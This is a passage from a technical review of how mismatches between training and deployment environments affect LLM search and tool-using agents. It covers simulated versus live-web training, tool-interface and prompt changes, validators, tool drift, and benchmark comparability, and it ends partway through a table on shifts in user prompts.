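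Real search also hurt two smaller models on BrowseComp, a set of very difficult web-research questions. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 6.2% to 4.1% and Qwen2.5-3B from 3.9% to 1.4%. These models had trained on the test questions without the answers, and had learned to name a candidate answer and then check whether it met the question's conditions. That strategy may depend on memories that the training strengthened.

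### Mixed results from web-trained agents

ASearcher's results are the most contradictory. Training on the web instead of locally raised its GAIA score from 26.2% to 38.8%, or from 27 to 40 of the 103 questions, but lowered its xbench-DeepSearch score from 43.0% to 32.0%. The two versions' averages across these benchmarks differ by less than a point. On seven standard question sets tested with a local copy of Wikipedia, the locally trained version averaged 56.6%, and the mismatched, web-trained version averaged 2 points lower, at 54.6%.

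The live web has no obvious property that would make it help on one set of research tasks and hurt on the other. Both sets are small, so some of each difference is probably luck. The scores are also Pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so they favour an agent whose answers vary over one that gives the same answer every time.

The agent that trained in SearchGym's simulation beat both versions, scoring 42.7% on GAIA and 49.0% on xbench-DeepSearch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate simulation is the better way to develop search agents. But they were testing their own method, and it differs from ASearcher's in more than the environment. Their agent trained on about 41,000 generated questions, starting with simple ones, and could open a page in full after reading the search snippets.

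In SearchGym's ablations, the agent's GAIA score fell to 34.0% without the gradual increase in difficulty and to 35.9% without the separate page-opening tool, both below the web-trained ASearcher's 38.8%. On xbench-DeepSearch, the two reduced versions scored 48.0% and 45.0%, still well ahead of ASearcher. The simulation was therefore good enough to train a competitive agent for the live web, but the agent's lead on GAIA depended on both the gradual increase in difficulty and the page-opening tool.

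Other choices have even larger effects. In the same tests on standard questions, a Search-R1 agent averaged 52.6% or 39.7% depending on which of two reinforcement learning algorithms had trained it. SearchGym training brought the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 58.6% but the instruction-tuned version to 46.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that increasing the training batch from 32 questions to 512 cut the Search-R1 method's score from 49.5% to 43.1%. When two research groups report agents trained in different environments, a gap of 5 or 10 points can easily come from settings like these.

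SearchGym's fictional world also tests agents where stored knowledge can't help. The SearchGym agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.6% of the simple questions and 41.1% of the complex ones, while the web-trained ASearcher of the same size answered 24.5% and 7.2%. The SearchGym agent had practised on questions from the same generator, so ASearcher's move from the web to a simulation may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, scored 69.4% and 47.6%, so a capable model can apparently do well in this world without practising in it.

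### The case for training on the real web

Zheng and colleagues argue that real-world training is a "fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. A fixed collection, they say, usually contains everything the agent needs, in clean passages of similar length. On the web, information can be missing, outdated or scattered over several sites, and the agent has to judge which pages are worth reading. An agent trained only on a fixed collection gets no practice in handling these problems.

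The DeepResearcher paper describes one case in which the agent found the right answer in its first search and kept looking for confirmation. In others, it rewrote a query after off-target results, or declined to answer when it found nothing conclusive. These are selected examples, and the paper does not check whether an agent trained by the same method on a local collection would do the same.

The main numerical evidence is a comparison with R1-Searcher on Bamboogle, which includes some questions that need information from outside Wikipedia. With a language model as judge, DeepResearcher scored 72.8% and R1-Searcher 65.6%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to training in a real-world environment. But although both agents had web access, R1-Searcher could search only Wikipedia and had to summarise the first three results, whereas DeepResearcher could search any site and choose which pages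 to open. DeepResearcher would probably have had an advantage on questions that go beyond Wikipedia even if both agents had trained in the same environment.

Results on the other question sets also count against this explanation. DeepResearcher's lead was larger on Natural Questions (9.6 points), HotpotQA (11.2) and PopQA (9.3), whose answers come from Wikipedia, than on Bamboogle (7.2), so something other than experience with the wider web must account for much of the difference.

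DeepResearcher's training questions also made only partial use of the live web. Zheng and colleagues removed time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs a company, because their answers change. They also removed any question that the model could answer without searching even once in ten tries. The second filter guards against the lucky guesses that Zhao and colleagues found in the standard training data, and it would work just as well with a local collection.

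Real-world training may still help with tasks that depend on recent, conflicting or badly formatted pages. Most tests so far use short factual questions with one fixed answer, so they are poorly suited to detecting that benefit. Yan and colleagues' comparison is more informative about the usual tasks, where real-world training improved results by about 2 points but took roughly 13 times the tool-call time.

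### Habits that carry over

Agents trained in different environments may learn to search in different ways. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* can follow an instruction to leave the answer out of the search results, or to return only part of the information, so that the agent has to take more steps. An agent trained this way has a reason to keep looking after its first search, whereas an agent trained with snippets that usually contain the answer has less reason to open any pages.

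Which habit is better depends on the snippets the agent sees in live use. If they usually contain the answer, the extra steps waste time and money, but if they are often incomplete or misleading, an agent that rarely opens a page will miss evidence. The Qwen Team reports that adding simulated training of this kind produced larger gains than real-environment training alone. As with SearchGym, the simulator's developers ran the test, and the deliberately difficult search results may have helped more than the simulation itself.

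SearchGym's agent opened pages more often than the web-trained ASearcher. On the live research tasks, it averaged 3.7 searches and 0.9 page openings per question. ASearcher averaged 5.9 searches and 0.07 page openings, so training on the live web had not taught it to read whole pages.

An agent's learned search habits can sharply lower its score when the limit on search rounds changes. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with different limits and then varied the limit in testing. With the Search-R1 method, an agent trained with a limit of eight rounds scored 44.3% under that limit but 21.0% under a limit of four. An agent trained with a limit of four scored 49.5% under that limit, so the mismatch lowered the score by 28.5 points, by far the largest drop in these studies. The documents and the search engine were the same throughout. The agent trained with a limit of eight had learned to search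 about four times per question, and the lower limit probably ended many of its attempts before it could answer.

The GiGPO agent trained with a limit of eight searches scored 43.4% under either limit because it averaged only 1.4 searches. Raising the limit to 32 did not help the Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of four, which still scored 49.5% and still made fewer than two searches per question.

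What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters. Zhao and colleagues compared two search-call formats. In the Hermes format, which Qwen's developers had already used in post-training, the call is a JSON object. In the Search-R1 format, the query sits between a pair of tags that the system prompt explains. Each agent used one format for both training and testing.

The familiar Hermes format gave the higher score in six of eight comparisons. Averaged over the four training methods, its advantage was 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The largest gain was 7.1 points. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B could not reliably produce JSON, so its training with Hermes failed completely. With the simple tags and the Search-R1 method, however, it reached 45.5%, higher than either of the other models with that combination.

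Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of Hermes to its consistency with earlier training. But the Hermes version also accepted several queries in one call and let the agent choose how many documents to retrieve, while the tagged version took one query at a time, so some of the gain may come from a more capable tool. The base model's failure is clearer evidence that an agent's earlier training limits which interfaces it can learn to use.

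## Experiments that change the tool interface after training

Developers often change a search agent's tool interface after training, which can make the agent fail in live use even if the documents and search engine stay the same. If the prompt describes the new interface correctly, the task is about as hard as before, so most of any drop in score should come from the mismatch between the training and live interfaces. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of tool-call formats could not measure such a drop because each agent used the same format in training and testing.

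### How a renamed parameter breaks a call

A tool definition gives the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. Suppose an invented search tool has this definition during training:

```json
{"name": "web_search",
 "parameters": {"query": "text, required",
                "after": "date, optional"}}
```

Its developers later rename both parameters:

```json
{"name": "web_search",
 "parameters": {"search_text": "text, required",
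                "published_after": "date, optional"}}
```

The tool does exactly what it did before. But an agent that sticks to its old habit writes this call:

```json
{"name": "web_search",
 "arguments": {"query": "Messi current club", "after": "2025-01-01"}}
```

The server rejects it because the required field `search_text` is missing. The agent gets an error message and can try again.

If the developers rename only the date field, the server may accept the same call, ignore the unknown field `after`, and return pages from any year. The agent may then name Messi's old club without getting an error. A validator, which is software that compares each call with the current definition, would catch this too if it rejected unknown fields. It would not catch a change in which `after` kept its name but now referred to the date when the search engine last visited a page, because the old call would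 still be valid.

Much depends on whether the developers also update the prompt. In an experiment from 2024, the prompt stayed out of date on purpose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions with a set of data tools. GPT-4 then changed the tools' names, parameters and response formats on the server. The model could learn about the changes only from the server's replies, which included error messages recommending newer tools. Its score on the easy questions fell from 70.2% to 37.2%, while a version trained on the changed server scored 66.2% there. The raw drop therefore splits as follows:

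$$\underbrace{70.2 - 37.2}_{\text{raw drop: } 33.0} = \underbrace{66.2 - 37.2}_{\text{mismatch cost: } 29.0} + \underbrace{70.2 - 66.2}_{\text{difference in difficulty: } 4.0}$$

The 29-point difference reflects more than familiarity with the new names, because the version trained on the changed server, called ToolEVO, had also practised recovering from errors and writing corrected tool descriptions into its own prompt. On a second set of changes that neither version had seen in training, ToolEVO scored 61.6% and the conventionally trained model scored 20.4%. Even in 2024, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could cope without such training, scoring 65.2% with the original tools and 60.2% with the second set of changes.

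Renaming does far less harm when the prompt shows the new names. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 requests taken from conversations, along with current tool definitions. Renaming and reordering the parameters lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and adding outdated examples to the tool descriptions lowered it by 1.3. These differences amount to two and four requests, so they could easily be chance. Adding one tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, almost as much as all the changes together (5.0). However, choosing between two similar tools is harder for any model, so that loss may not come from unfamiliarity. Qwen3.5-9B also had no special training on these tools, so it had no strong habit to overcome.

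### A search habit tied to one prompt

Reinforcement learning can create such a habit. In *CHART*, Zhang and colleagues studied the habit of parallel search, in which an agent sends several queries at once before reading any results. With about the same search budget, an agent that could search in parallel answered 51.3% of questions correctly in an average of 2.5 turns, while one that searched step by step answered 47.3% correctly in 10.9 turns. The parallel agent also processed 60% fewer input tokens, because a model processes the whole conversation again at every turn.

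They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and allowed it up to five turns of up to five calls each. The reward depended on the final answer, with a small bonus for correct format and nothing for searching in parallel. The harnesses differed only in their system prompts. Of the 33 prompts, 19 asked for parallel search or mentioned it as part of an agent format, and 14 didn't mention it.

After training with a single prompt, the agent searched in parallel on 91% of turns under that prompt. It did so on 45% of turns under other prompts that mentioned parallel search, and on 2% under prompts that did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a routine rewrite of the prompt can silently remove a behaviour the model has learned.

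Most of the gap between prompts existed before training. The untrained model already searched in parallel on 63% of turns under the training prompt, 37% under the prompts that mentioned parallel search, and 5% under the others. Training raised the first rate by 28 percentage points and the second by 8, and lowered the third by 3. This widened the gap because the habit hardly spread beyond the training prompt.

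### Why mixing prompts failed and rotation worked

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues tried training with several prompts at once, in fixed pools of 3, 5, 9 and all 33. No pool raised parallel search above 13% of turns under the prompts that did not mention it, and the pool of 33 left it at 1%.

They attribute this to GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts at the same question, here 16 under the same prompt. Once nearly all 16 attempts search in parallel, the model learns nothing more about parallel search from that prompt. With a small pool of prompts, this happens soon. With a pool of 33, each prompt gets too little training, because the 512 attempts in each training step cover only 32 questions, or about one per prompt. This explanation fits most of the results, but too little training should not by itself make parallel search rarer, and with the pool of 33 it fell from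 24% of turns before training to 18% afterwards, averaged over all the prompts.

CHART uses the same prompts but changes which ones are active over time:

1. Training starts with a few prompts, for example three, under which the model already searches in parallel fairly often.
2. Every 20 steps, a short test with 50 questions per prompt measures how often the model searches in parallel.
3. Any active prompt that has reached 85% leaves the pool.
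4. An unused prompt takes its place. CHART picks the one whose rate is closest to 60%, within a range of 40% to 80%. If no prompt falls in that range, it takes the one with the highest rate.
5. Active prompts that have not reached 85% stay, and the cycle repeats.

When the model searches in parallel on about 60% of attempts at a prompt, GRPO can compare those attempts with the ones that don't. As parallel search becomes more common, its rate also rises on prompts where it started near zero, until GRPO can make the same comparison there.

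The results depend heavily on the schedule for rotating prompts. With three active prompts, the agent searched in parallel on 89% of turns under 12 prompts it had never trained with. This figure fell to 8% when replacement prompts were random and to 7% when rotation stopped halfway through training. It was also 7% when prompts were removed as soon as a running estimate reached the threshold, apparently because extra practice before the next scheduled test helps establish the habit. With nine active prompts, it was 3%.

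### More parallel search, little more accuracy

The table compares behaviour with accuracy in two tests. One used the 12 unseen prompts with questions like those in training, and the other used a shopping task with new questions and prompts and a different search environment. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts in training | Parallel turns, unseen prompts | Accuracy, unseen prompts | Parallel turns, shopping | Accuracy, shopping |
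|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2 | 35.8 | 5 | 37.5 |
| One, fixed | 0 | 40.6 | 11 | 38.1 |
| Three, fixed | 2 | 49.6 | 17 | 38.1 |
| All 33, fixed | 0 | 33.8 | 6 | 36.2 |
| One at a time, rotating | 71 | 39.2 | 52 | 42.9 |
| Three at a time, rotating | 89 | 51.3 | 59 | 43.7 |
| Five at a time, rotating | 99 | 50.6 | 81 | 42.6 |

With three prompts at a time, rotation raised parallel search under the unseen prompts from 2% to 89% of turns, but accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 51.3%. The test repeated the same 150 questions under each prompt, so the 1.7-point difference may be chance. An agent that never searches in parallel can make only five calls instead of 25, but it was almost as accurate, so five calls were apparently enough for most of these questions. The agent that rotated through one prompt at a time searched in parallel far more often than the one with three fixed prompts,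 yet it was 10 points less accurate. On these questions, the main effect of not searching in parallel under unseen prompts was extra time and computation rather than fewer correct answers.

Rotation had a clearer benefit on the shopping task. Agents trained on fixed pools did no better, or barely better, than the untrained model, while these three rotating versions gained about 5 to 6 points. In a further shopping test, the untrained model's accuracy ranged from 31.6% to 41.8% across three optimised prompts, while that of a CHART agent trained somewhat longer ranged only from 45.0% to 49.0%. The test did not include an agent trained on a fixed pool, so ordinary training might also have reduced the sensitivity to prompts.

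### Knowing the task and operating the interface

CHART changed only the wording of the prompt. A new action format is a bigger change and can greatly reduce accuracy. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task competence, knowing how to solve a problem, from interface competence, being able to carry out the solution through a particular harness.

They trained Qwen3-4B by distillation, having it imitate successful runs of the larger Qwen3-32B. One of their tests was the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark where the model operates simulated systems such as a file system or a car. The model had to write its calls in one of three formats: its built-in tool-call format, JSON text, or Python-style text. The tasks, functions and limits were the same for all three. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four training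 runs for the trained models.

| Trained through | Built-in format | JSON | Python-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Built-in format | 53.8 | 0.1 | 14.2 |
| JSON | 23.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Python-style | 31.5 | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| All three | 60.2 | 50.2 | 49.1 |

Subtracting scores within each column gives the loss from mismatch. With JSON, for example, the model trained on JSON scored 47.7% and the one trained on the built-in format scored 0.1%, a loss of 47.6 points. The other five pairings showed losses of 13.9 to 33.5 points. These are much larger than the losses from switching search engines, even though only the system prompt and the layout of calls and replies changed.

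Changing the tool interface after training does not always lower scores. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, a model trained through built-in tool calls scored 1.7% when tested with them, while a model trained through a Python code harness scored 9.2% on the same test. The first model had only 45 training examples, so it may have learned too little.

Lee and colleagues devised harness rehearsal to separate learning the tool interface from learning to work out what to do. The prompt spells out every operation, so the model practices using the required format but gets almost no practice in deciding what to do. In one example, the model lists the files in a folder, takes the first name that does not start with a dot, and creates a new file whose name includes it.

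The model then had to solve ordinary BFCL tasks in its built-in format:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
| Tasks solved through the two other formats | 8.5% |
| Rehearsal in the built-in format | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |
| Tasks solved through the built-in format | 55.2% |

Rehearsal and training through other formats each made the model worse alone, but together they matched direct training in the target format. Over four runs, training through other formats gave scores between 8.2% and 26.0%, and adding rehearsal raised them to between 54.9% and 58.8%. The model had evidently learned the tasks through the other formats but could not apply what it had learned in the target format. The transcripts of the low-scoring runs support this, since the model wrote a call as JSON or Python-style text in about 40% of its turns and made no built-in call in more than a quarter of its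 attempts.

More training data does not explain the gain. Lee and colleagues found the same benefit when they cut the combined data to the size of the task data, and rehearsal in a format other than the target made the result worse than task training alone. The separation was less complete on a set of reasoning puzzles, where task training and rehearsal each gave about 20%, the combination gave 37.0%, and direct training in the target harness gave 54.7%.

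Rehearsal in one format can also make a model fail in another. After rehearsing only in the built-in format, the model scored 0.0% with JSON. A model already trained on all three formats kept its performance in them when 186 rehearsal examples in a fourth format, based on XML tags, were added to its training mixture. Its XML score rose from 19.9% to 36.6%, and the other three scores moved by at most 1.2 points. A developer who has to change an agent's format could therefore restore much of its performance with simple exercises, as long as the old formats stay in the training data.

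### What reinforcement learning leaves intact

Lee and colleagues did not find this kind of damage with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train the untuned model on a benchmark of tasks with medical records, through only one harness. Its success rate in that harness rose from 36.1% to 59.8%. Among three other harnesses, the rate stayed at 5.0% in one and rose in the other two, from 24.3% to 25.1% and from 50.1% to 57.2%.

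These results are consistent with CHART, where reinforcement learning under one prompt produced a habit that vanished under others. Lee and colleagues tested whether performance in other harnesses got worse, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether a new behaviour spread to them. On the first question, CHART also found no damage, as training under a single prompt raised accuracy under unseen prompts from 35.8% to 40.6%. On the second, the medical test likewise showed limited spread, with a gain of 24 points in the training harness but only 0 to 7 points elsewhere.

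A mismatch between the training and test harnesses can still greatly reduce the gain from training. Lee and colleagues also applied GRPO to a model that had already learned three harnesses by distillation, including Terminus-2, which works through a command-line terminal. Training through a different harness raised the model's Terminus-2 score from 27.3% to 31.9%, while training through Terminus-2 itself raised it to 53.1%, a difference of 21.2 points.

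Reinforcement learning may do less harm than distillation because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from another model's text. But the comparison was not controlled. The distillation runs used a learning rate ten times higher and also trained the model to predict the harness's replies, whereas GRPO trained only on the model's own tokens. GRPO also ran for just 12 to 15 steps, so the weights may have changed too little to cause much harm.

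### Using other harnesses to rescue failed attempts

Training an agent across harnesses can also improve its performance with its original harness. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) started with one harness and had a language model write variants, each meant to fix a particular kind of failure. The variants kept the same environment interface, and each usually fixed some tasks and broke others.

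During training, the agent first makes eight attempts at a task in the original harness. If all eight fail, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so Harness-S picks eight harness variants that look suited to the task, and the same model makes one attempt in each. If some of these succeed, GRPO can learn from the contrast. The table gives the average success of Qwen3.5-4B in the original harness on app tasks (AppWorld), software repairs (SWE-Gym) and database tasks (DBBench).

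| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 49.0% | 22.5% | 64.0% |
| Original harness, extra attempts after failure | 51.9% | 23.3% | 64.7% |
| Fixed mixture with Claude Code | 46.7% | 23.3% | 62.8% |
| Fixed mixture with four variants | 47.8% | 24.4% | 61.9% |
| Harness-S | 56.9% | 28.8% | 71.0% |

The fixed mixtures lost 1 to 2 points on two benchmarks and gained 1 to 2 on the third, so adding harnesses indiscriminately again helped little. Harness-S gained 6 to 8 points over ordinary training, of which the extra attempts account for at most 3. What the agent learned in the variants carried over to the original harness, probably because it could write calls the same way in both and was learning from its own attempts.

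The trained agent also beat the conventionally trained ones in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in its own harness. The best harness for an agent can change as it learns. On AppWorld, choosing a harness for each task added 13.5 points before training and 4.6 afterwards. This is compatible with the ceiling-minus-mismatch result of Mu and colleagues, since a harness variant that compensates for a weakness stops helping once training removes that weakness.

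### Errors that a validator can catch

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, by Sigdel and Baral (2026), distinguishes three kinds of failed call. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the tool's definition, for example by omitting a required field. An execution failure is a valid call that cannot run, such as a request for a missing file. Semantic misuse is a valid call that does not help with the task. A validator catches interface misuse and the tool reports execution failures, but semantic misuse raises no error. In the paper's experiment, machine-readable definitions reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. This is weak evidence, since the only model tested had 0.5 billion parameters and solved none of the tasks.

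When developers rename parameters or add tools, a validator can detect most of the resulting errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied such changes to their 300 conversational requests and more aggressive versions to 200 requests from BFCL. Qwen3.5-9B then got 67 requests wrong that it had previously handled correctly, and a validator could detect 65 of those bad calls. But of its 102 other wrong calls, which the changes did not cause, 31 looked valid.

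Their repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, uses this. It checks each call's tool name, required fields and argument structure. If the call is invalid, the model receives a list of the errors and one chance to correct them. If the call names no tool, the model must first choose one of the available tools. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversational requests and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL, while token use rose by 33% and 47%. Simply asking the model again raised accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. The layer recovered 52 of the 67 new errors and broke none of the calls that had been right both before and after the interface changes. Some of the gain came from fixing mistakes unrelated to the changes.

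The layer worked less well with Llama-4-Scout, which often failed to name a tool even when asked again. On BFCL, the layer recovered only 1 of that model's 11 new errors. The changes were also easy for a validator to handle, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately left the tools' behaviour the same.

The harness also affects whether an error is visible. Software could have detected when Lee and colleagues' model wrote a call as JSON text instead of using the built-in format. But their BFCL harness treated any reply without a built-in call as the end of the turn, so the agent had no chance to correct itself. The CHART agent's return to step-by-step searching would pass any validator, since every call is valid and the answer may well be right. A developer would notice it only by tracking the number of turns or queries.

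An agent that receives an error message may still fail if it does not know how to recover. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made tools fail at random. Some errors were explicit, such as timeouts and changed definitions, and others were silent, such as outdated or false data. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. This was a stress test in which up to 40% of calls were eligible to fail.

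Unfamiliarity with tool failures seems to explain only a small part of the performance loss they cause. On retail tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3% with working tools and 20.1% with failing ones, a drop of 44.2 points. Reinforcement learning with failures raised the second score to 26.4% and left the first almost unchanged, so the measured effect of unfamiliarity was 6.3 points. Without that training, adding notes on alternative tools and likely recoveries to the prompt helped more, raising the score with failing tools to 36.9%. Unfamiliarity may account for more than 6.3 points, since better training might have taught the model to recover without such notes.

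### Changes that raise no error

The hardest changes to detect leave every call valid but alter the result. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in ordinary programs rather than live tool calls, collecting 60 documented cases from Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. One change makes an enumeration print as 3 instead of `Priority.HIGH`. Another makes Python's `sum()` return a more accurate number that no longer matches stored totals.

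Language models had to repair programs affected by the changes, and a release check then ran each repaired program on some inputs. The researchers built every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments and measured how many of the wrong ones would pass the check. With typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one input chosen to test the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. For silent changes alone, the share fell from 57.1% to 8.0%.

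A language model that saw only the release note and the task's visible requirements wrote test inputs that were nearly as good, letting through 7.0%. The figure rose to 15.7% when the check used only the inputs that the model classified as still requiring the old output, because this often excluded the inputs that would have exposed the change.

Targeted tests were less effective against a stronger model's mistakes. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had models write whole programs freely, then examined the incorrect programs that ran without errors. The targeted input cut the share of these programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna's figures are imprecise because it wrote few incorrect programs.

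A similar check for a search agent would replay queries whose results depend on the changed feature. In the invented example, a search for Messi's club with results limited to 2025 would expose the broken date filter, but a search for his birthplace would return the right answer even with the filter broken.

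## Evidence from live benchmarks and deployed systems

Researchers choose what to change in a controlled experiment, such as the search engine or the name of a tool, while changes in live use come from website owners, search companies, tool developers and users. Measurements of live systems can show which changes occur and how often, but they rarely include the comparison needed to tell how much of the resulting error comes from a difference between training and live use.

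### How fast the live environment changes

*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates from 15 crawls between 2013 and 2021 that about 27% of addresses on German university websites turn over each year. At that rate, 96% of addresses would be gone after ten years, far more than Pew's figure. University sites may be unusual, and a page can drop out of a crawl while it is still online. Neither figure includes pages whose text changes while their address stays the same, and these changes may matter more when a model answers questions about current facts.

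Search results change faster. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated the same queries after about two months and compared the links by Jaccard similarity, the number of links in both sets divided by the number in either. Ordinary search had the highest similarity, at 45%, which is about six shared links between two lists of ten. The AI search systems changed more of their links, but their answers still covered much the same topics, so new sources do not necessarily produce a new answer.

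Some of this variation occurs even when almost no time passes. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Google's results for 100 queries differed noticeably between two calls about a week apart, and also, though less, between two calls made almost simultaneously. AI systems add their own variation. Across 60,000 responses, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, found that two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) therefore uses repeated runs on the same day to estimate how much answers vary when the web hasn't changed.

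*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examines why AI search engines cite some pages of a website more than others, and how much of that pattern persists over 90 days. Within a two-week window, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable, so about a third was noise. Two weeks later, the shared part of the variation was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks it was 14%, 29% and 0%, so more than half of the repeatable variation had disappeared.

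Public tools change too. Many agents reach them through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside software. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP server registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers' records changed, but only 3.3% of their short descriptions did. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. How much change an agent encounters therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses.

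*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in the same registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% (about 21% of all servers listed) had changed what they advertised. Some 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier, for example by rewriting a description, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't store the tool definitions that a model reads, so neither Bharti nor Kraishan could use it to track them.

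In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how the tools themselves change. They tested 1,869 remotely hosted services every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. They also traced the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

A server's replies can change even when its version number does not. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeating identical calls to 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave replies that differed from their original ones, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

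### What tool changes cost

Liu and colleagues also measured how agents cope with changing tools. They had a language model write 201 tasks for 123 servers. Another model then revised the servers' code in up to five rounds, imitating changes real developers had made. In a separate test, they used 50 older versions of real servers. A language model graded how well each agent completed its tasks, on a scale of 1 to 10.

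| Agent's model | Original servers | After five simulated rounds | Current real versions | Older real versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

All three models did better with the current versions of the tools than with the older ones. Developers move from older versions to current ones, so the last two columns don't confirm Liu and colleagues' view that real updates cause the same problem as the simulated ones. The choice of tasks may explain the drops in both tests. Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for a particular set of tools and kept only those that passed checks with these tools, so the models would probably score lower with any other version, older or newer.

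A mismatch between training and live use also does not explain the drops. Nothing indicates that the models had trained with the original tools, and they received the definitions of whichever version they were using. They seldom broke the rules for calling a tool, but their planning and reasoning errors rose by about a third. In one example, a revised description told the agent to look up station codes before searching for train tickets. The agent then searched only two stations and missed other trains between the cities.

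Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, compared with 0.13 for removing one. As in the tests of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, an extra tool may simply make the choice harder, so the loss is not clearly due to unfamiliarity.

### Comparing the open web with a frozen collection

One apparent way to measure the cost of live search is to compare an agent's scores on the open web and on a frozen collection. The best-known pair is BrowseComp, which uses the live web, and *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which provides a fixed collection for many of the same questions. *CAFE* (2026) gives the reason for freezing it, which is that a live search service changes in ways that testers cannot control. But the two tests differ in much more than freshness:

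| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,266 | 830 |
| Documents | The open web | 100,195 |
| Search engine | A live service | A local retriever that all agents can share |
| Evidence | May have moved or disappeared | Checked by people and included |
| Distractors | Whatever the search returns | Chosen to be challenging |

The frozen test is easier because the evidence is always present among relatively few documents, but the distractors chosen for it make it harder. The 436 missing questions may also differ in difficulty from those that remain, since BrowseComp-Plus needed questions whose evidence could be collected and verified. If an agent scored ten points lower on the open web, any of these differences could be responsible.

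Other versions also change the questions along with the document collection. *CORE* (2026) describes one with 232 questions and a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023, and another with 553 million web documents, about 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus. The larger version includes only questions for which its documents support every step of reasoning. A better test of freshness would use the same questions and retriever with copies of the same websites from two dates.

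Even scores on the same frozen collection may not be comparable. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), the official protocol uses the language model Qwen3-32B to judge answers. *CAFE* instead reports exact match, and training raised a Qwen2.5-7B agent's score on that measure from 4.4% to 7.7%. The official protocol also records evidence recall, the share of the known evidence documents that the agent found. A low score with high recall suggests that the agent misused its evidence, while low recall suggests a problem with the search. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of the evidence, so testers cannot calculate recall in the same way.

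A benchmark can use live search and still have fixed answers. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses questions whose answers stay the same over time, and *VistaHop* (2026) adds a date to any question whose answer might change. These benchmarks test whether an agent can find a stable fact through a search engine whose results change, but not whether it notices that a fact has changed.

FreshQA includes changing facts, but the scores of Ponkshe and colleagues' small models on it are weak evidence about much larger current systems. The answer key for such a test also has to be updated as facts change, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. If the key is out of date, a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong.

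### Changes in what users ask

Users' questions change, as do the documents that answer them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied changes in users' prompts with a framework called LENS. They took prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and grouped them by date, type of user and location, which gave 192 combinations of training and test groups.

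Fine-tuning three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models. For every combination, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the test group. The table gives the average results.

| What differed from the test prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% |
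| Type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

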